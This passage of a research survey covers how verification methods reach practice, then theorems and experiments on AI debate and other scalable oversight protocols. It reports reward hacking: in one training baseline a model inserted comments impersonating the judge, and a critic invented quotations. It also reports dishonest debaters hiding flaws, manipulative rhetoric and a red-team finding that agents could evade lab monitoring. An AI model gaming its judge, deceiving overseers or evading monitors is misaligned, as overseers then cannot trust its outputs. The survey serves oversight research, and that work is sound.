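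A ready-made specification helped Intel with arithmetic and Microsoft with drivers. In interviews by Brugger and colleagues, 11 of 29 participants said that verification is feasible only with well-defined requirements, or is of limited use without them. AT&T's NewCoRe project is a counterexample, because its engineers benefited partly from discovering that many of their requirements were inconsistent. A specification is also not enough on its own. In proof systems, the program to be run serves as the specification, so theorists had one from the start, but they lacked a practical prover for decades.

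Most of the evidence for building tools that ordinary engineers can run comes from model checking. At Rockwell Collins, developers began writing their own properties once translating a design took only minutes. Intel's Core i7 project succeeded without such tools because the company could afford specialists, who worked out about 800 conditions by hand. Specialists can therefore bring a method into one important project, but easier tools matter more for spreading it to others. Respondents to the 2020 survey disagreed about who should build these tools. 38.5% wanted academics to develop usable tools, while 36.2% wanted academics to stop at prototypes and leave the rest to industry.

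Researchers who worked inside companies, or helped found them, shortened several of the lags. Examples include Holzmann at Bell Labs, Shamir at News Datacom and Longfellow's designers at Google. A 1991 study by Berniker, cited by Pfleeger, likewise found that personal contact between developers and users was the most common and effective way to transfer technology. Amazon is the main exception, since Chris Newcombe discovered TLA+ through his own reading, but 30 years after the invention of model checking.

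General growth in computing power explains little of why the lags shortened. If computers doubled in speed every two years between 1985 and 2011, they became about 8,000 times faster. A proof that would have taken a hundred trillion years in 1985 would still have taken 12 billion in 2011. Faster machines also speed up the ordinary computation, so they don't reduce how many times slower it is to prove a computation than to run it. With 8,000 times the speed and memory, a model checker that lists states one by one can handle only 13 more bits of state, whereas binary decision diagrams added more than 300.

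Better hardware mattered more once the mathematics was good enough. Alur and colleagues attribute the success of modern SAT solvers partly to their use of current processors, and the 2026 trial of Ethereum block proofs used sixteen graphics cards. But better hardware also lets engineers build larger systems, which are harder to check.

Redwine and Riddle also identified an advantage for technologies that are small extensions of something already in use. Intel's quick adoption of bounded model checking is an example. Block proofs similarly extend rollup technology, but this has not been enough to make Ethereum's validators rely on them.

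### Ideas that never reached a product

All these comparisons are biased toward ideas that succeeded. Several well-known verification ideas never reached users or did so only after major changes. For instance, nobody has put the original PCP constructions into a product, although later SNARKs adapted their central technique.

Outsourcing with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a machine calculate with data it cannot read, is a more recent example. In 2010 Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry and Bryan Parno proposed the following method:

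1. The customer prepares a scrambled circuit in which each possible output bit has a long random label.
2. The customer sends an encrypted input, and the machine works through the circuit without being able to read it.
3. The machine returns the encrypted labels for the correct answer. It cannot guess the labels for a wrong one, so the customer can detect cheating.

The encryption lets the customer reuse the scrambled circuit, which takes a lot of work to prepare. But calculating with encrypted data was far too slow for this purpose, and no known product uses the method. Its three inventors went on to help develop quadratic programs, a different way to check an untrusted machine's work, and these led to Zcash's first proofs.

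Leaving such ideas out makes the typical lag look much shorter. The table covers seven ideas from the early years of proof systems and counts only products that used the idea in roughly its original form.

| Idea | Published | First known product | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat and Shamir's identification protocol | 1986 | 1990 | 4 |
| Guillou and Quisquater's protocol | 1988 | By 1994 | At most 6 |
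| Schnorr's protocol | 1989 | By 2014 | At most 25 |
| Recipe of Ben-Or and colleagues | 1988 | 2025 | 37 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs by colouring a network | 1986 | None | At least 40 |
| Proofs with several separated provers | 1988 | None | At least 38 |
| Original constructions for the PCP theorem | 1992 | None | At least 34 |

The four ideas that reached products took at most 18 years on average, with a median of at most 15.5. The average is close to Redwine and Riddle's 17 years, but only by coincidence. The other three ideas have not reached products, so nobody can yet calculate an average for all seven. The median for all seven is at least 34 years, because four of the lags are at least that long.

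The result also depends on how much an idea may change before it counts as a different one. If Zcash counts as a use of the colouring theorem and the rollups of 2020 count as a use of PCPs, the median lag falls to 28 years. These seven ideas are not a complete list, and a different selection would give different numbers.

The earlier range of one to three years from a workable design to a product has the same bias, because it comes from Pinocchio, Zerocash and Longfellow, all of which succeeded. Of the six prototypes in the earlier benchmark table, only Pinocchio led to a product that quickly. Ginger and Zaatar, which could check an answer nearly as fast as Pinocchio, led to no known products. Someone choosing among the six prototypes in 2013 could not have counted on a product within three years, or at all.

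Some errors are in the opposite direction, because successful methods can stop being counted as formal methods. One respondent to the survey by Garavel and colleagues said that a formal methods tool usually gets a new name once it succeeds. Others pointed out that type checking, which automatically catches certain programming mistakes, is now so common that people use it without thinking of it as a formal method.

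## Theorems about overseeing AI: debate and its successors

In 2018 theorists began adapting proof systems to the supervision of AI, with an AI model as the prover and a person or a weaker model as the verifier. They treat human judgment as an oracle, or black box, and count questions to it separately from ordinary computation because each one takes a person's time.

### Why the classical theorems do not carry over

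Shamir's theorem about what a single prover can establish, IP = PSPACE, depends on turning logic into polynomials and testing them at random points, where the variables can have values other than 0 and 1. The verifier can't do this when a step of the computation is a person's opinion on whether a paragraph is misleading. A computer stores the paragraph as a string of zeros and ones, and if the first digit were changed to 5, there would be no paragraph for the person to judge. Li and colleagues note that the classical method would require being able to "read the code" behind human judgment, and they doubt that this is possible.

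Chen and colleagues quote a rule from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. IP = PSPACE does not. The rule matters most when the judge is human, because an AI judge is an ordinary program and a classical proof could in principle cover it. Even then, the proof would show only what the program outputs, not whether a person would agree.

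### A second prover

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed two provers with opposing interests. They reasoned that a person may miss a flaw in an answer, so a second system should be rewarded for pointing it out. The second system may be wrong about the flaw, so the first needs a chance to reply, and so on. They proved that with perfect play, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Chen and colleagues give another reason for the second prover: the debate theorem relativizes, meaning that it still holds when all parties can query the same black box.

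One example in the 2018 paper is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

1. Alice must divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15.
2. Bob knows that only 11 and 13 are prime in the upper half, so he challenges that half.
3. Alice says there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the range from 12 to 15.
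4. Alice says that 12 to 13 contains one prime and 14 to 15 contains another. Bob challenges the range from 14 to 15, and Alice has to name a number. She picks 15.
5. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

The judge only has to add some numbers and check one. Doubling the range adds one round, so counting the primes up to a trillion takes about 40 rounds. The same method could count how many paragraphs in an archive a lawyer would reject, because the judge asks the lawyer about only one real paragraph. No step requires an opinion on a meaningless input, so the theorem holds for any oracle.

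*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that the judge needs to read very little. Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob names one step that he disputes. Naming one of a million steps takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits and three more, which give the result of the disputed step and its two inputs. Mario Szegedy co-wrote both this paper and the 1991 paper about a PC monitoring a herd of supercomputers.

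In both theorems, the debaters have unlimited computing power, like Merlin in the early interactive proofs. Bob can win the debate about primes only if he knows which half contains the error, and for very large numbers no real computer could count the primes to find out. Irving and colleagues also acknowledged that their proposal depends on an empirical claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

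### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem from human debates about physics. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake.

Their example is RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits that is too large to factor by known methods. A quick test shows it is not prime. A dishonest debater who claims it is prime can split the claim into two parts, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that one part must be false but cannot tell which without making progress on factoring the number. Dividing the ranges further hides the false step among more true ones.

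The judge cannot distrust all long arguments, because honest and dishonest ones can look the same. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The opponent of a correct argument can also claim that it contains an error they cannot locate. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or would hold up even if a few steps were wrong.

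### Writing out the whole argument

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras found a solution for arguments small enough to search in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), presented at a conference in 2024. Alice writes out her whole argument, including the answer to every question that calls for human judgment. Bob checks each step and names one that is wrong. The judge needs only a fixed number of human answers, however long the argument is. The debater defending the correct answer has the higher expected score even if both debaters have only realistic computing power.

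Theorists took 23 years to get from the first interactive proofs to the "muggle" prover of 2008, which needed only a realistic amount of computation. They took five years to make the same step for debate.

The drawback is the length of the argument. If each claim rests on ten smaller ones and there are six levels, Alice must write a million claims at the bottom level. An AI system that submitted a change to a large program would have to explain every part in enough detail to answer any objection in advance.

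### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, revised from a 2025 preprint) describes a debate in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim to debate further, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and earns points if she is right.

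Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says one of them must be false and gives each a 99% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 points when the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Over 100 tries, she would expect to gain 0.99 points in total and lose 0.99, so hiding the flaw earns her nothing on average.

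An honest Alice can lose too if her argument is delicate, because Bob can make the conclusion look doubtful by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. The theorem's guarantee that she can win therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a small chance of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most ρ times as large, where ρ is a modest number. If a conclusion needs all 100 subclaims to be true, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each could make the conclusion certainly wrong, as in the example. If the conclusion needs only a majority of studies and two thirds support it, ρ is 4. The protocol rejects a true claim if Alice has no stable argument for it.

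The preprint's main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and co-authored the revised version.

The corrected theorem still has weaknesses. It limits Alice's success only on average over many questions, so she may still win with some false answers. Bob's winning strategy also depends on the strategy Alice has already chosen. The bound on the computation Bob needs includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, from 64 for two subclaims to about a billion for ten and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99.

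### Returning to a single prover

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally capable AI models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. They ask whether a verifier could work with a single, untrusted model.

Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient single-prover method works for every computation that consults an oracle. Chen and colleagues explain that the difficult cases are those in which every answer from the oracle matters. Suppose a prover claims that an even number of people in a group of 1,000 would approve of a plan. Changing one person's answer changes the result, but if the prover misreports one answer, a verifier who asks ten people has a 99% chance of missing the lie. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* notes that this obstacle remains even if dishonest provers have limited computing power.

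Chen and colleagues therefore restricted the problem to robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. One of the three co-authors, Yael Kalai, had also helped design the 2008 protocol. In outline, their method works as follows:

1. The prover commits to a list of all the oracle's answers.
2. It proves that the claimed result follows from that list. This part of the computation no longer contains an oracle, so the classical techniques work.
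3. The verifier puts a random sample of the questions to the real oracle and compares the answers.

If changing up to 5% of the answers cannot change the output, a prover that reports a false output must have falsified more than 5% of the answers. A verifier that checks 90 answers at random then has less than a 1% chance of missing every false one. The method is more complicated when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the verifier must also check that the prover listed the right questions.

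Chen and colleagues argue that it is natural to require robustness because people make mistakes and an important result should not depend on one answer. They suggest that redundancy, such as taking the majority answer of several people, could make many tasks robust. Redundancy protects against occasional human error, but it does not make their own example robust, a contract in which every passage must be correct, because a prover can still hide one bad passage. In a contract of 1,000 passages, one wrong answer in 1,000 changes the verdict. If nine people judge each passage, five wrong answers in 9,000 can change it, which is an even smaller fraction.

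Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that needs only one oracle query and does not require robustness. It works when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. A database can be converted into that form, but nobody knows how to do this for human judgment.

### Rejecting sensitive arguments

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a debate protocol that covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, with simpler rules. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either show that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case Alice loses immediately, or pick a subclaim at random to examine.

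In the earlier example, Alice said that two thirds of the published papers, or 66 of 99, supported a scientific claim. If most of the 99 did not support it, Bob had at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one of her 66 at random.

If Alice had said that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, she would be wrong if even one of those 50 did not. Bob would have only a 1-in-50 chance of finding it with each pick, and would have to check all 50 papers to be certain. The protocol lets him object instead that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice would then lose even if all 50 papers did support the claim.

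Li and colleagues' measure of sensitivity is about 4 when Alice lists 66 papers and exactly 50 when she lists 50. These values multiply across levels of subclaims, so with three levels and a sensitivity of 4 at each, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. Running 293 debates raises the chance to 99%. Checking everything would mean examining 99³ claims, or nearly a million.

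Bob needs to know how much the conclusion depends on each subclaim, but not which subclaims are false. Honest play also wins on every individual question, whatever the other debater does. For Bob, winning means almost certainly exposing a false claim over enough repetitions.

The paper also proves that no other protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. Whatever the plan for choosing which answers to check, a liar can put the false answers where they are least likely to be checked. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, a reliable method therefore needs on the order of 4³ checks. This limit counts Bob's checks as well as the judge's, so it does not contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge checks very little but Bob checks everything.

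### Rewinding the prover

A verifier who runs an AI model on its own machine can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask something else. The model cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first because it has no memory of having given one. Barnes and Christiano had already suggested saving a copy of a debater so that the opponent could question it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, published in October 2026, builds this into a single-prover protocol for robust computations:

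1. The prover prepares a long encoded record of the computation, including the oracle's answers, but does not send it.
2. The verifier saves the prover's state and asks for one entry. It restores that state before asking for each further entry.
3. The verifier tests whether the entries are consistent, much as it would with a PCP, and checks a sample of the answers against the real oracle.

In Kilian's argument, a tree of hashes kept the prover from inventing entries to suit the questions. Rewinding does this without cryptography. It also allows a lower security level, because a cheating prover gets one attempt per run and cannot retry in private. When the researchers adapted an existing proof system this way, its prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster.

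They tested the full protocol on a small task. The oracle was an image classifier that predicts a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. Each computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image, then took a majority vote on whether the image showed a particular digit. The table gives median results. Its last two columns compare each party's time with the time taken to run the computation directly.

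| Views of the image | Verifier's oracle queries | Direct run | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 µs | 46 times | 117 times |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 67 million (2²⁶) | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The number of queries hardly changes because the votes are about equally robust at every size. In a typical case, reversing the result would require changing about 31% of the answers. Each random check therefore has at least a 31% chance of exposing a false result, and 76 checks reduce the risk of missing it to less than one in a trillion.

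Checking was faster than a direct run only above about seven million views. The threshold is this high because every oracle answer was already stored in a table and took very little time to look up. If each answer took a person one minute, a direct run with 67 million views would take about 128 years of continuous work, while the verifier's 80 questions would take 80 minutes.

But the prover needs all 67 million answers. A real model would have to predict people's answers, and if its predictions were 99% accurate, it would pass all 76 checks only 47% of the time. A practical version would have to tolerate some honest errors.

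The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but not that it was needed for this task. As the researchers point out, the verifier could have estimated the vote without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. They also selected images with fairly clear votes. The protocol is useful for computations that process the answers further or use them to choose later questions, and the experiment included neither. The measurements also leave out the overhead of saving and restoring a large model. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the verifier does not rewind.

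### Progress on the five milestones

| Result | Date | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with all-powerful debaters | 2018 | First theorem |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 2023 | Feasible in principle, if the debaters can write out the whole argument |
| Prover-estimator debate | 2025, corrected version 2026 | Feasible in principle for stable arguments with few subclaims at each step |
| Impossibility for single provers with arbitrary oracles | 2025 | None, since it rules out a general method |
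| Debate in which the judge reads very few bits | February 2026 | First theorem |
| Single-prover protocols for robust computations | July 2026 | First theorem |
| Sensitivity-based debate | October 2026 | Feasible in principle for arguments with low sensitivity |
| Rewinding | October 2026 | Prototype with measurements |

None of these papers describes a product. The rewinding prototype came eight years after the first debate theorem, while the first prototype based on PCP theory came 26 years after the first interactive proofs. But rewinding is not a form of debate, and its developers could reuse components from proof systems that others had spent years improving. Researchers have also had language models debate each other, under looser rules than the theorems require.

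### What the theorems take for granted

All these theorems assume that human judgment can serve as an oracle, which always gives the same answer to the same question and whose answers define what is correct. But people disagree with each other and change their minds, and Irving and colleagues worried that people might simply believe what they want to hear. Judges may also have to check a step in an argument without understanding its terms. In one of the 2018 paper's examples, someone who does not know the field has to decide whether a statement about a "free functor" follows from three others. The logic is simple enough to check, but Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy.

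The usefulness of the protocols for stable or robust tasks also depends on how many important tasks have that property, which no theorem can establish. A review of scientific evidence may have it, because one bad study rarely changes the conclusion, but a security audit usually does not, because an attacker may need only one overlooked hole. Barnes and Christiano believed many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check.

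The theorems also assume that the AI systems play well, and training has to produce systems that do. Irving and colleagues described a cycle that could occur in training. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and one of them starts lying again and wins. Li and colleagues' protocol may make training easier, because honest play is the best strategy against any opponent.

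Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could tell from Alice's average score whether training with prover-estimator debate had worked. But the theorem shows only that a good enough Bob exists, so a high score could also mean that training had produced a weak Bob. The scores may also be hard to measure, because with a stability factor of 4 and three levels, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average of only 1/256 of a point.

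The safety of a single-prover protocol depends less on training, because the verifier will probably reject a false result whatever the prover has learned. Training must still produce a model that can prove true results, or the verifier will reject those too.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, sets out what a developer would have to show. The developer would have to show that training came close to the best strategies for both debaters, that the system makes few mistakes with those strategies, that the error rate stays low while the system is in use, and that the remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm. A debate theorem mainly supports the claim that well-trained debaters make few mistakes, so the developer would need other evidence for the rest.

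## Experiments with AI oversight protocols, and their use in training

Experiments are needed to find out whether real judges reach better verdicts after hearing a debate, and whether a model trained on those verdicts becomes more truthful, because no theorem can establish either. Researchers have studied judges since 2018, mostly by having people argue or by prompting existing models. Training is more expensive and harder to get right, and the most informative results date from 2026.

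### Judges who cannot see the evidence

The 2018 debate paper included a small experiment with handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels and used it as the judge. Two programs had access to the whole image. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns choosing pixels to reveal, without being able to misreport them. Both planned their moves by searching ahead, as a chess program does, and neither learned from the games.

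The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, while the honest side won on 88.9% of the images when the debaters chose the six pixels. These figures are not directly comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits in the first case and only two in the second. On the other hand, the liar could use whichever of the nine false digits worked best, though it had to name that digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time.

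*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate on questions about a science-fiction story. Two people who had read the story argued for different answers before a human judge who had not, and could show the judge short, verified quotations. The baseline was consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

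Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear benefit with AI debaters on similar questions. The researchers had each debater draft 16 versions of an argument and another model pick the most persuasive, rather than training the debaters. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

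| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy without help | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, six pixels | Image classifier | 59.4% | Not tested | 88.9% |
| Irving and colleagues, four pixels | Image classifier | 48.2% | Not tested | 85.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

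In all these experiments, the debaters could show the judge evidence it lacked. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text. Some of the gain therefore probably came from delivering evidence, not from exposing bad reasoning.

### Judges who can see everything

Someone overseeing an advanced AI system may have its full output and still be unable to tell whether it is right. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate in a similar situation, with weak AI judges on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Elasky and colleagues describe the effects of debate on these problems as weak or absent. In the same year, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. Elasky and colleagues note that this training made the reasoning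 easier to follow, which is a different goal from making the conclusions true.

Elasky and colleagues then investigated when debate helps. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with models they prompted but did not train. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the baseline, the strong model defended its solution without a critic.

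The score measured how well the judge recognised both correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised it by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. These two conditions may explain why debate helped, but five pairings are too few to confirm it.

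Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In training, accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for flawed work. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

### Judges with mistaken beliefs

People who judge a debate also bring their own opinions to it. In the 2025 paper *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate between two AI advisers beat consultancy by 4% to 10%. Sceptical judges who began with the wrong answer also moved towards accurate views, with a gain of 4.7%.

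*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used scientific topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, without special training. The debaters' only advantage over the judges was greater expertise, since no text was hidden from the judges.

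Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy after consultancy was about 50%. The debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards, though guessing would have produced about 46 correct answers. Combining the judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

AI judges without an assigned belief were much more accurate to begin with, and debate had mixed effects on them. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this change was not statistically significant. One possible reason for the difference from Elasky and colleagues' results is that a judge can test an objection to a program by working through the code, but cannot check a historical claim from the transcript alone.

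Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could sway human judges. They had 369 people judge AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story, and in some debates they rewrote one side's arguments in a manipulative style. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure estimates the effect of rhetoric already selected to work. Training could select for such rhetoric in a similar way, because it rewards arguments that win.

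### Training on the verdict

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the kinds that earn high rewards more common. If the judge assigning rewards makes predictable mistakes, the model can learn to cause those mistakes instead of giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early training experiment that again used questions about texts hidden from the judge. Training a model to win debates against copies of itself made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate. But a developer who uses debate for training mainly wants the model's own answers to improve.

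Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured those answers. Working at Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself and did not see the correct answers. Each round of the debate had four steps:

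1. The model, in the role of Alice, writes a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of Bob, writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

In the baseline, the judge read Alice's solution without a critique. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training she did this in almost every solution. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell.

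With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline. A model rewarded for matching the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which is more useful because a developer without the true answers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so does not know when to stop training.

This success depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues think that models will probably learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. However, some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit prevents Bob from explaining them fully.

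Even with the limit, training did not make Bob honest. His instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but he earned a reward only for objections, and late in training he rarely conceded. With a weaker judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the standard judge.

In a separate test, the researchers used the true answers to train Bob. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but improved slowly at convincing the judge of the truth. This is a problem for debate, which needs a critic that can win by being right. Kenton and colleagues also cite a concurrent experiment by Wells and others in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

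Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training by generating 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critique fixed this. Selecting the strongest critiques brought no measurable further benefit. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that critics that did not learn alongside Alice gave results similar to or worse than the baseline.

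Both findings could be correct, because choosing among 50 solutions can only find tricks the model already uses occasionally, while long training can discover new ones that an unchanging critic fails to expose. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that training the critic may help only once the solver has learned to exploit an untrained critic.

A judge's mistakes can also have larger effects in training than in a single debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a model learns, and that debate is not always the best way to learn from a given judge.

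### Critics of critics at DeepSeek

A method that resembles debate has already been part of large-scale training, as Li and colleagues point out. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A correct final answer does not guarantee correct reasoning, and many theorems have no final number to check. DeepSeek therefore trained models for three roles:

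1. The verifier reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward depends on how close this score is to the one that mathematicians gave.
2. The meta-verifier reads the verifier's criticism and rates whether the flaws exist and justify the score.
3. The generator writes a proof and then assesses it. Most of its reward comes from the verifier's score for the proof.

Without the meta-verifier, a verifier could receive the full reward for giving a score of 0 to a proof that deserves it, even if the flaw it reported did not exist. DeepSeek multiplies the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a baseless criticism rated 0 receives no reward.

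The reward also encourages the generator to be honest about its mistakes. The maximum reward is 1, with 0.76 for the proof and 0.24 for the self-assessment. If the proof is worthless, the generator can still earn 0.24 by accurately describing the proof's flaws, but it earns nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

Mathematicians scored the first proofs, but in the last two rounds of training the models labelled all the new ones, counting a proof as correct if repeated checks found no genuine flaw. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human scored 90. Mathematicians assessed these proofs, so the results do not depend on the model's own verifier.

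DeepSeek's method keeps the idea that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. It also keeps repeated checks, but without the soundness guarantee that repetition gives a proof system. Suppose the verifier has a 50% chance of noticing a flaw each time it reads a proof. If the checks are independent, 64 of them will almost certainly find it. But if training has left the verifier unable to notice that kind of flaw, all 64 will miss it. DeepSeek's method has no proven limit on the chance of such an error, and its generator started as a copy of the verifier, so both may miss the same flaws.

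The method also lacks completeness, because a correct proof can fail if the verifier reports a nonexistent flaw and the meta-verifier accepts it. It does not have the opposing incentives of debate either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on a game in which one debater's gain is the other's loss, but DeepSeek's verifier is rewarded for matching a label, not for defeating the generator. Theorems about the best strategies in a debate therefore do not apply. Shao and colleagues instead base their design on practical observations, such as the fact that people can find flaws in a proof without seeing a model solution.

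### What laboratories run in 2026

Recent documents from two other leading laboratories describe monitoring, not debate. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. The interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

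OpenAI reports in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The independent evaluator METR tested an earlier version of the company's monitoring and reported several ways for an AI agent to avoid detection (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, October 2026).

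Neither kind of monitoring is based on a theorem about proof systems. A monitor checks for signs of misbehaviour, and finding none does not give the same assurance as a proof.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both done research on debate. Anthropic (2023) described a plan to train debaters against each other, with a judge trained on questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 paper describes an experiment, not the training of a released Google model. No public document shows a laboratory using an oversight protocol derived from a theorem, though a laboratory may use debate without having announced it.

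### Work without an answer key

The experiments on debate measured accuracy against known answers. For work such as choosing a research project, the closest substitute for a known answer is expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, or about nine fewer pairs than the model.

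Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and two other new models scored close to chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

These results suggest that debate would currently add little on this kind of work. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising a good answer. On TASTE, an AI critic would be worse at this than the human judge. A critic might still point out a specific mistake that the judge missed, but the test did not measure that.

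### The milestones debate has reached

| Milestone | Tasks with checkable answers | Tasks without |
|---|---|---|
| First theorem | 2018 | 2018, if human judgment acts as a consistent oracle |
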